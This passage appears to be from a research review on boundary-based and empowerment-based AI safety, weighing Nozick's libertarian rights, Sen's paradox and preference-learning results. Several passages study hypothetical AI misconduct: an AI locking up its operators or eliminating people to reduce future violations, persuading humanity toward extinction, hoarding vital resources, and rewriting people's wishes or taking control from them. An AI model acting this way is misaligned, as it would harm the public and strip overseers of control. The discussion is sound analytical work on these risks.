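Critch excuses a boundary crossing that follows the system's own decision rule, which for one person roughly means consent. For a group, the rule is whatever best predicts what the group will do, whether or not its members approve. If a village of 1,000 always obeys seven elders, its rule is the elders' will. An AI building a mine there would need only the elders' agreement, even if 900 villagers objected. If a general seized power in a country, his decisions would soon best predict what the country does, and he could invite the AI in on everyone's behalf.

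Okin had noticed the same problem in political debates about culture. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she warned that a group's negotiators are often its older men, whose interests may differ from those of its women and girls. Voting would be fairer, but someone has to decide who may vote. That can be the point in dispute, as it would be for the children the Pueblo rule excludes.

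Asking every individual for consent does not solve this either. Critch praises the Belmont Report, the American principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful institution should respect people's autonomy. Such principles centre on the consent of each participant, but research can also affect people who took no part. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the blood to study where the tribe's ancestors came from, and some findings conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. Even if every donor had agreed to that study, the results would have concerned the whole tribe.

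Sometimes a group's refusal is clear without any formal procedure, though few groups are as isolated or as united as the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. The islanders have driven off visitors with arrows, and Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. An AI could recognize this boundary from their behaviour alone. They may also have no immunity to common diseases, which is a strong independent reason to respect the boundary.

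More often, contact changes a group through thousands of choices that its members make separately. Suppose 8,000 people speak a language, and in each generation half the children grow up speaking only the national language, which they hear in films that an AI makes for them. If the population stays the same size, 1,000 speakers remain after three generations. Nobody has forced anyone to give up the language, whereas Canadian boarding schools took Indigenous children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. The AI could slow the decline by making fewer films in the national language, but it would then be withholding films the children want in order to preserve a language their grandparents value.

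An AI could enforce a firm's access rules, or even a ceasefire line between two armies, without judging what happens behind them. A culture has no such line to enforce. An AI could detect a fall in the number of speakers, ceremonies or recipes, but the numbers wouldn't show whether the change was bad. The number of Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet also fell within a few generations, partly because of campaigns by foreign missionaries. On a graph, that decline could look just like the death of a language. To prevent the death of a language but not the end of foot-binding, an AI would have to know which of them people have reason to regret.

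## Libertarian rights as a precedent for boundary respect

Philosophers have argued for fifty years about rules that protect individuals however they choose to live. In an online comment addressed to Critch and Dalrymple, the philosopher William D'Alessandro wrote that a morality based on boundaries has much in common with the libertarian tradition since Robert Nozick. He encouraged people interested in boundaries to read that literature before trying to reinvent it.

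In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers what a state may do if individuals have rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he concludes that a legitimate state does nothing except protect the rights to life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick calls this the night-watchman state, a name Neyman and Dalrymple later borrowed for AI.

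### Limits on what an agent may do

Someone who cares about rights can try to minimize the total number of violations, an approach Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Or she can treat other people's rights as limits on her own actions, which he calls *side constraints*. In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime is rampaging through part of a town, killing and burning, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Suppose the mob would otherwise kill ten people. If the official wants to minimize violations, he will punish the man. Under a side constraint he may not, even though ten people will die.

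Nozick admits that this can look irrational, since anyone who thinks violations are terrible should presumably want fewer of them. He replies that people are separate. Ana may accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because she gets the benefit herself. The innocent man gets nothing for his punishment, and there is no larger being, "society", that suffers in one part and gains in another.

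This argument depends on what persons are like, so it does not extend to everything with a causal boundary. Critch's definition also fits cells and countries, but a cell has no life of its own to lead in Nozick's sense. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may explain why an official shouldn't sacrifice one man to save ten without showing that he must refuse when the number is ten million. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but that is the most important case for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes.

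An engineer might try to turn the constraint into a score by giving the AI an infinite penalty for its own violations. Nozick considers a version of this and calls it gimmicky. It also fails when outcomes are uncertain, because nearly every act has some chance of injuring somebody, and an infinite penalty multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. Pouring tea would then have the same score as firing a gun, and the AI would have no reason to prefer it.

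### Staying out or policing everyone

An AI that minimizes boundary violations has to watch everybody, which an AI that respects boundaries would not do. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning murders, and a test flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people. An AI that treats boundaries as side constraints would detain none of the innocent people. An AI that minimizes a weighted total of violations would detain all 10,098 if it counted a murder as more than 102 times as bad as a detention. It would also have to examine all million people to run the test.

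Dalrymple has described his aim in both ways. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes him in January 2023 favouring an AI that would "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". In August 2023 he instead described keeping a powerful AI in a box and extracting only plans that do not violate people's boundaries. The later version requires much less of the AI, but it leaves people to defend themselves against everyone else.

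A reader of the compilation objected that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right although it violated his boundary. The compilation's author wondered whether the theory should minimize net violations, then worried that this came too close to utilitarianism. Nozick's theory doesn't need that step, because his constraint forbids aggression and allows force against an aggressor. He suggests an upper limit on defensive force:

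f(H) + r × H

H is the harm the attacker would do, f(H) is a permitted amount at least as large as H, and r is the attacker's responsibility, from 0 to 1. If H is 10 and f(H) is 15, a victim may do up to 25 units of harm to a fully responsible attacker and 15 to one with no responsibility. She may never use more force than she needs.

To apply this formula, an AI would have to judge responsibility. Nozick imagines that someone throws a man down a well, where he will crush the person at the bottom. Critch's definition could help here, because the man's own decisions would explain his fall only if he had jumped. It would help less with a woman who fires a loaded gun that she believes is a toy. She decides to pull the trigger, so the AI would have to know what she believed to see that she meant no harm. Nozick also mentions innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks. He leaves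 these cases unresolved, but says that any view centred on non-aggression must settle them.

An AI could also pursue a goal within constraints. It could give people better locks or offer vaccines to volunteers, and choose whichever permitted plan prevented the most violence. Paying for this raises another difficulty for Nozick, because taxing Ana to protect Ben appears to use her property for his benefit. He says one could consistently defend an "ultraminimal" state, which has a monopoly on force but protects only those who buy a policy, although he goes on to argue for protecting everyone. This difficulty comes from his view of property, and a boundary rule that covers only bodies would not forbid a tax.

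### Crossing first and paying later

In his fourth chapter, Nozick describes a line around each person in "moral space" that others may not cross without consent. He then asks why they shouldn't be allowed to cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the person no worse off than before.

One reason to require consent before crossing a boundary is that someone who could cross first and compensate later would keep all the profit. Suppose Ben would pay up to €100 to lay a cable under Ana's garden, and she would accept €20. If he has to ask first, they will agree on a price between the two. If he may dig first and compensate her later, he owes her €20 and keeps the entire €80 gain.

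Fear is another reason. If a stranger told someone that his arm might be broken next month and that he would receive $2,000 for it, he would be afraid, even if he had envied a neighbour who collected the same sum after breaking an arm. If assault were allowed as long as victims were compensated, people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and no attacker would owe them anything. Nozick thinks this gives the public a legitimate interest in prohibiting assault. People do not fear having a car borrowed in the same way, if they know they will be fully compensated.

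Nozick does not prohibit every boundary crossing without consent, because sometimes nobody can ask for it. The victim may be unknown in advance, or hard to reach, like a monk who has taken a vow of silence. Nozick is inclined to allow some crossings with compensation when they arouse no fear and reaching an agreement would cost too much, but he admits he has not found a precise principle.

A boundary rule for AI would need something similar for accidents. But we can't determine what full compensation is by measuring causal effects. Whether €20 leaves Ana as well off as before depends on how much she cares about her roses, which an AI can't learn from recording how much soil it moved.

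### One chance in ten billion

Suppose an AI wants to launch a satellite, and the launch gives each of 8 billion people a one in ten billion chance of being killed by debris. The expected number of victims is 8 billion ÷ 10 billion = 0.8. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.8) ≈ 55%

An absolute ban on risking a boundary crossing would forbid the launch. It would also forbid driving to work and almost everything else, since these acts put somebody at slight risk.

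Nozick considers a limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But he cannot see where the natural-rights tradition would set the limit, because it treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. If the limit were one penny and a death counted as a loss of $10 million, nobody could impose more than a one in a billion chance of death on anyone. The launch would be allowed because its expected harm is a tenth of a penny per person, even though it has a 55% chance of killing somebody.

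A limit on the risk to each person also ignores whether people would die separately or together. An experiment with a one in ten billion chance of killing all of humanity gives each person the same risk as the launch, and the expected number of deaths is again 0.8. But if the launch killed anyone, it would probably kill one or two people, while the experiment would kill everyone. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe has to treat them differently, so it needs a separate limit on harm to humanity as a whole.

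Small risks also add up. If the AI carried out a thousand such acts a day, each would stay under the limit, but together they would kill about 292,000 people a year. Nozick saw this problem for a society of separate people, where no individual is to blame for the total and somebody would have to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to continue. A single AI could at least keep count of its own risks, but it would still need some way to rank a satellite against a hospital when both would use up part of the same risk allowance.

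The alternative to a ban is for the AI to compensate people for the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, paying the victims' estates would cost $8 million on average. Paying everyone on Earth a tenth of a penny for bearing the risk would also cost $8 million, plus the expense of making 8 billion payments. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks because everybody benefits from being free to do so. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never gets the benefit. Fried's argument would apply even less well to an AI, since people cannot impose comparable risks on it in return.

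D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, adds that a threshold gives an AI no guidance when every option exceeds it. An AI that must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction needs to rank extinction as worse, but a bare prohibition rules out both equally. Dalrymple's limit on the chance of a serious violation also needs a reason for where it is set and a ranking of the plans that exceed it.

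### Smoke and elbow room

Pollution raises the same problem as small risks, except that the small intrusion is certain. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that strict natural property rights would forbid far more than their defenders expect. If smoke from a neighbour's fireplace gets onto Ana's property and into her lungs without her consent, a rule against every crossing of her boundary would forbid the fire.

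Nozick wanted to avoid this result. He would permit pollution if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it harms, and he thought they should actually pay. Nobody sues over twenty cents of damage, even if 200 million people each suffer it and the total is $40 million, so he suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public. This may be sensible policy, but it decides which boundary crossings to allow by comparing costs and benefits, which depend on what people want and can afford.

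In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012), David Sobel objected that libertarians give people very strong protection against even trivial infringements. It is plausible that nobody may take Ana's kidney to help two strangers, but much less plausible that she has an equally strong claim against mildly toxic fumes or the tiny risk from an aeroplane overhead. If protection instead depends on how serious the harm is, we need a way to measure seriousness, which a boundary around the body doesn't provide.

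The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack replied to this kind of worry in *Elbow Room for Rights* (2015). He argued that rights exist so that people can live in their own ways, so any reasonable account of them must leave everyone room to act. If Ana's right against smoke meant that nobody could ever cook, it would defeat the purpose of having rights. This is a good reason to reject the literal reading, but the boundaries then depend on a view of what people need to be able to do, such as cook or travel.

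Almost the same difficulty arises for AI, because Critch's measure of infiltration counts bits of information, not harm. Dalrymple's exemption for a body's normal operating conditions resembles Mack's elbow room, and setting its limits requires the same kind of judgement.

### A locked cabin in a blizzard

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. She breaks into a cabin locked for the winter, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she acted rightly but still infringed the owner's rights, so she should compensate him. Nozick's constraints, if absolute, would forbid her to break in even if she would otherwise freeze to death.

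A boundary rule that protects only people's bodies avoids the problem, since a cabin isn't part of anyone's body. The problem returns if designers extend the rule to homes and belongings, which they have good reasons to do. An AI guarding the cabin would then have to recognize an emergency and decide that saving a life matters more than protecting a window.

The problem of rescue is harder for a boundary rule to avoid. On the view of rights that Nozick examines, failing to provide someone with what she badly needs does not violate her rights. If Ana is drowning and the robot is standing beside a rope, it can leave the rope there without violating her rights. This problem arises under any theory of property, because Nozick's constraint and a bare boundary rule both contain only prohibitions. A rule that kept Ana's power above a minimum would require the robot to throw the rope. Heitzig and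 Potham's protection of a person's last bit of choice, which they defend as a minimal individual right, might require it too.

Nozick limits what owners may do with things that others need. He holds that a person may not take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because his ownership would leave others worse off than if nobody had owned it. But a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because the drug would not exist without her. He applies the same limit to someone who traps an enemy by buying all the land around him. Dalrymple's test had trouble with people being walled in with concrete for the same reason, which is that a person can be imprisoned without being touched. An AI with a boundary rule could adopt Nozick's limit, but it would need to judge who is worse off and what baseline to compare against.

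### Two readers and one book

Respecting rights can also conflict with doing what everybody wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example involves two men, whom economists now call Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to be made to read it.

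| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose an AI ranks three outcomes: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. The AI lets each man decide about his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so if the AI also respects unanimous preferences, each outcome ranks below another and none is best.

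An AI that ignored preferences completely would avoid Sen's paradox, but one that allowed exceptions for consent could not ignore them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can even conflict with one another. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ana wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to be different. If both wear white, Ben's right favours his changing to blue. Ana's right then favours her changing to blue to match him, and so on for ever.

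Nozick answered that rights remove some matters from collective choice and leave each person to settle her own, rather than ranking outcomes. Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and Wulf Gaertner with Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, among others, later developed this into the *game-form* account of rights. A game form lists the moves each person may make and the result of every combination. Ana's right is her freedom to put on either shirt. If she picks white and Ben picks blue, she may be disappointed, but nobody has violated her rights.

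This account suits a boundary rule well, because an AI could protect the moves without calculating which result is best. In the case of the book, Prude leaves it alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. They could sign a contract that Prude will read it, but Sen pointed out that enforcing such a contract would threaten liberty. An AI enforcing it would have to watch Prude to make sure he was reading and not just turning the pages. The account also leaves open which moves belong to whom, so someone must already have decided that reading a novel is Prude's own business.

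### When an AI follows its rules too well

D'Alessandro argues that rules against harm may themselves lead an AI to threaten humanity. He discusses *deontological* theories, which judge many acts by duties and prohibitions instead of by their overall results. A common version holds that reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for giving benefits. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. Creating that life then scores 100 − 10 × 20 = −100, so having children is wrong, even though the child would be glad to be alive. If harms count only twice as much, the score is +60. D'Alessandro mentions reducing the weight on harm as a remedy, but notes that the closer the two weights are, the closer the theory comes to simply adding up good and bad results.

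An AI that believed procreation was wrong might only refuse to help with it. It would become dangerous if it tried to minimize its own future wrongdoing. D'Alessandro imagines that such an AI expects people to use it to fill the galaxy with perhaps 10²³ new minds. It could then prefer to eliminate about 10¹⁰ people now to prevent this. An AI with a rule against violating boundaries could reason the same way. If it expects its ten operators to order 1,000 forced vaccinations, it can reduce its own violations from 1,000 to 10 by locking up the operators. Designers could prevent this by applying the rule to each act when the AI performs it, so that preventing future violations can't justify committing one now.

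Some philosophers argue that strict duties against harm would forbid almost any action. Driving to the shops slightly changes the traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore who is born, and some of those people will suffer. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that deontologists must accept this argument only if they must also accept that procreation is wrong, which most of them deny. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's answer that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as anyone can tell, the drive doesn't make any particular future person more likely to suffer, so it is permissible.

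These replies work for people, who usually give up a principle when it leads to a monstrous conclusion. D'Alessandro doubts that an AI would do the same, but his argument is about what moral theories imply, and he doesn't test how any real system behaves. A language model that has learned ordinary moral judgement along with its rules might also reject the conclusion, though relying on that judgement would mean abandoning the attempt to do without it.

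A boundary rule is safer than these theories in one respect. Conceiving a child crosses no boundary that the child already has, so a rule that counts only crossings gives an AI no reason to oppose births. An AI that had to minimize violations against everyone who will ever live would have such a reason, because people who are never born cannot be attacked. Dalrymple's phrase about "existing" beings avoids this problem but leaves out anyone born later.

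Neither kind of rule clearly stops an AI from persuading people to die out. D'Alessandro thinks a very persuasive AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders, and that honest argument is hard to distinguish from manipulation. An argument also reaches people through their hearing, so it doesn't count as a boundary violation.

D'Alessandro thinks libertarian duties may avoid the case against procreation, because creating a child need not mean using it. But he worries about people who build deadly viruses in their garages and about monopolists who own a scarce vital resource. The virus case is a problem for any rule that applies only once someone crosses a boundary, while the monopoly case depends much more on property rights. He suggests that an AI could acquire a large share of the resources that civilization depends on and refuse to sell them at prices people could afford. If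 the AI's purchases gave it full rights of ownership, hungry people who broke into its grain stores would be the aggressors, and it would be allowed to use force to keep them out. Under a rule that protected only bodies, it would not be allowed to shoot them, but it could still keep them out with a wall.

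## Whether capabilities are easier to model than preferences

Du and colleagues illustrate the case for modelling capabilities with a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. If the robot tries to guess where she is going, it opens B by mistake. If it tries to raise her empowerment, it opens both B and C and leaves the others shut, because A is too narrow for her and D leads to the same place as C. It can do this without knowing her destination, but it has to know how wide she is and where every door leads.

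### What each approach needs

The table compares what an AI must know about Ana under four approaches.

| | Inferring preferences | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | Respecting boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each action leads to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including effects inside her body |
| How she acts when she wants something | Yes | No, it assumes perfect skill | Yes, for every possible goal | Only to judge consent |
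| Which goals are possible | Yes | No, but someone decides which outcomes differ | Yes | No |
| What she actually wants | The AI works this out | No | No | Only what she agrees to let in |
| Where she ends and the world begins | No | Only which actions are hers | Only which actions are hers | Yes |

Inferring preferences and calculating goal-attainment power need nearly the same information. To infer a goal from an action, an AI can use Bayes's rule:

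P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The human model supplies P(action | goal). Suppose Ana turns the kitchen handle 90% of the time when she wants the kitchen and 10% of the time when she wants the study. If the AI considers both goals equally likely and sees her turn the kitchen handle, it can infer a 90% probability that she wants the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham's robot would already have the two percentages and could watch her turn the handle, so it would have the information it needs to infer her goal. It forms no belief about her goal because its designers leave out this calculation.

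### Two readings of one poker hand

The human model has to come from somewhere, and watching people is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. A reward function R states what she wants, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, mistakes and biases. Her behaviour π is then

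p(R) = π

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat. That pair is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are exact opposites for this hand.

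Watching Alice play more hands would not solve the problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows what a person would do in every situation, and prove that it still cannot separate p from R, because for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who pursues her aims well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite aims and pursues them equally badly.

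When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that Alice wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases, including how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations, although they argue for this last step informally and present it as a conjecture.

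People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People did not get these beliefs from observation alone, and an AI would need them too in order to judge human motives.

### The same gap in measuring power

Channel capacity avoids the problem because it assumes a perfectly capable user, but that assumption can make it inaccurate for people who make mistakes, as in the earlier example of two doors with swapped wiring. Similarly, a gate at the top of the stairs removes an option from a toddler, so it lowers her channel capacity unless the AI predicts that she would otherwise fall.

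Goal-attainment power corrects for this with a human model that takes a goal and returns behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. Together, the two papers suggest that if behaviour alone cannot reveal Ana's planner, it cannot reveal how much power she has, though neither paper proves this.

Suppose Ana goes to the kitchen on nine evenings out of ten and to the study on the tenth. At least three models of Ana fit this record. The table shows her power under each model, assuming that the two rooms are the only goals, ζ = 2 and there is no discounting.

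| Explanation | Chance of reaching the kitchen if she wants it | Chance of reaching the study if she wants it | Power | Change that would raise her power most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always wants the kitchen and sometimes slips | 90% | 90% | 0.70 bits | None |
| She follows a habit, whatever she wants | 90% | 10% | −0.29 bits | Connect both handles to one room |
| She always wants the study but mixes up the handles | 10% | 10% | −5.64 bits | Swap the handles |

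If the first explanation is true but the robot believes the last, it will swap the handles, and Ana will end up in the wrong room nine times out of ten. An error in the human model can therefore do as much harm as an error about what she wants.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests that an AI could estimate how carefully people choose by observing them. But to count Ana's mistakes, the AI has to know where she wanted to go each evening.

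A better way to learn about people's skills is to give them tasks. A driving examiner doesn't need to know where someone wants to drive to find out whether she can park. The robot could likewise ask Ana to go to the study and see whether she gets there. It would have to assume that she is trying, but that is a mild assumption. This is an advantage of modelling capabilities rather than preferences, because an examiner cannot set a test of what someone wants when nobody has given that person a goal. Such tests work best for small, safe tasks, and would be much harder to run for the abilities that matter most in a catastrophe, such as a country's ability to keep its power stations running after its AI systems had failed.

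Effective empowerment and Critch's decision rule need only a record of behaviour, so the theorem does not affect their calculation. It does matter when designers want to know whether these measures protect anybody. The guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes one particular planner, the exponential rule described earlier. To tell whether Ana let something across her boundary knowingly or by mistake, an AI also has to separate what she wanted from what she did.

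### What an AI can observe and what it can ask

Physical limits are easier to observe than wishes. A bolted door stops Ana whatever she wants, and her wants usually change before the door is unbolted. But not all limits are physical. A man who hasn't left his flat for a year may be too frightened to go out, or he may simply like being at home. He has lost most of his power in the first case and none in the second, but someone watching from the street couldn't tell which is true.

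Errors may also matter less if the AI does not have to guess a goal. A robot that is 70% sure Ana wants the garden, and opens only that door, fails her 30% of the time. If it opens all four doors, it helps her wherever she is going. This works as long as the robot can help with every goal with little effort. If it can open only one door, empowerment gives it no reason to choose the garden over the study.

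An AI that ignores people's goals can still serve someone badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an AI does, there is some possible set of preferences for which its loss is at least half the worst possible. The theorem also applies to an AI that raises people's power. For example, such an AI would poorly serve a man who wants to live as a monk.

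Knowing a person's preferences creates a danger, because an AI that tries to satisfy them may find it easier to change them. Suppose Ana's present wishes will be 60% satisfied whatever the AI does, but the AI could give her new wishes that it can satisfy completely. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the new wishes are the ones that count, it expects a score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604 from changing her wishes and 0.6 from leaving them alone, so it changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI serving an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person. Goal-attainment power has a similar fault, since a robot can raise a clumsy person's score by deciding for her.

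The best argument for learning preferences is that people can talk. If the robot asks Ana which room she wanted, one honest answer rules out most of the explanations that fit a year of observing her evenings. Her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The AI has to assume that she means what she says, and people's answers can change with the order of the questions. But most people rely on that assumption every day, and it is much easier to defend than an exact figure for how carefully she turns handles. Talking also helps with capabilities, since she could tell the robot that she can't reach the garden handle.

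### What language models know about people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain their own and each other's motives, so they have probably absorbed many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an AI would need. If so, the theorem still holds, but it is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one such model matches human judgement. In the study, 468 people rated 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five ratings per reply, and OpenAI's o3 model rated the same replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. A typical person's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32.

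So the model matched the group better than most of its members did. We should expect some of this gap, because one person's hurried rating contains noise that averaging removes. The raters were also looking for specific faults in a chatbot's reply, which is very different from saying what they want out of life. A model that predicts the average person well may still be wrong about Ana.

In robotics, some researchers already use large pretrained models to infer what task a person has in mind. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) contrasts this with methods that correct a user's movements as she steers a robot but do not infer the task or plan its later steps. A robot arm using such methods can steady Ana's hand as she pours tea, but it can't fetch the milk in advance because it has not inferred what she is doing.

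The same models would make power easier to measure, since Heitzig and Potham hope to use them to list possible goals. Better language models therefore make both approaches easier, and weaken the argument that designers should choose capabilities because preferences are too hard to learn. A different argument for capabilities is that an AI can predict what people want without trying to bring it about, so designers still have to make that prediction its aim. But the AI also has to learn what people, actions and goals are before it can use a formula for power, even though a short formula may look easier to build in than everything a language model knows about human wishes.

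### Experiments with both kinds of assistant

Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment in their grid world with movable blocks. When the simulated person started in the centre and the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, she reached it in all 100 trials. She needed 2.6 steps on average, about half as many as with the empowerment assistant. Her success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. With the empowerment assistant, she always reached her goal.

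The failures happened because the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. She then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new clues, and the two stayed stuck until the trial ran out of time. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would have freed the square. Letting her tell the assistant to move the block would also have worked.

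Later comparisons also favour empowerment, but they are weak evidence about how hard preferences are to learn. In one of the *Overcooked* kitchens, the assistant that inferred rewards scored 39, below the 69 scored by one that moved at random, so that version of reward inference was a poor one. The goal-pursuing assistant in Yang and colleagues' experiments could apparently observe the goal, and the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained relied on a language model's predictions of what programmers would write. None of these experiments included an assistant that could ask the person what she wanted.

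### Grading chatbots on human agency

Sturgeon and colleagues measured agreement with human raters only as a check on their main project, a test of how far AI assistants support people's agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. The test covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. The table gives the average scores of 25 models, the newest from 2025.

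| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a missing fact instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement that the user has included | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a decision such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
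| Encourage learning | Helps the user think without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with 10 points, and a grading model deducts points for listed faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help with a problem but doesn't want a direct explanation. The grading model deducts 7 points for a complete solution, 5 for a method that leaves her nothing to work out, 4 for a lack of guiding questions, and 2 for giving no direction for further learning. An older Claude model made all four mistakes, which added up to 18 points in deductions, and scored zero.

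The student asked not to be given the answer, so the assistant replies well by doing what she wants. In the tests about important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide and explains why, but the assistant is expected to refuse. Someone had to judge that asking for hints expresses a person's agency and that asking for a decision threatens it. Many people would agree, but a woman who has thought about her job for months may reasonably want somebody else to decide whether she stays. Counting her options would not show whether her request threatens her agency, because she can still stay or leave whatever the chatbot recommends.

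Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these judgements. They accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, and that some people would think it right for a companion chatbot to accept that role. They also tell developers not to use the scores as a target. The results support this advice, since Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at accepting unusual values, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models were not reliably better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7%.

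The test grades single replies to simulated users, so it doesn't measure whether anyone gained or lost control over their life. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest measuring that with randomized trials, for example in education.

### Starting with all goals equal

Heitzig and Potham describe a middle course between ignoring a person's goals and relying on a guess about them. The robot starts by giving every possible goal the same weight, then adjusts the weights as it watches the person. The designers set how fast it learns and how fast it forgets. At one extreme of these settings, the robot only empowers people, and at the other it is an ordinary assistant that pursues what it thinks they want.

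One simple rule would multiply each goal's weight by P(action | goal)^α after every action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The robot never learns if α is 0 and follows Bayes's rule if α is 1. Suppose Ana turns the kitchen handle ten evenings in a row, with the 90% and 10% chances from before. The next table shows the robot's estimate of how much power she would lose if it locked the study and left the kitchen open.

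| Learning rate α | Weight of the kitchen against the study | Loss from locking the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.15 bits |
| 1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | less than a billionth of a bit |

After ten evenings, the fastest learner has almost no reason to keep the study open, because it treats an option Ana hasn't used recently as one she will never want. Having the robot gradually forget what it has learned prevents this. If it also moved the weights a fifth of the way back towards equal each night, the study would start each evening with a weight of about 11% even with α at 1, and locking it would lose about 0.17 bits.

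Slow learning also limits the harm from a wrong human model. If the robot believes that Ana mixes up the handles, it becomes more confident that she wants the study each evening she goes to the kitchen. It is 99% sure after three evenings with α at 1, but takes three weeks to get there with α at 0.1, which gives Ana more time to notice what the robot is doing and correct it.
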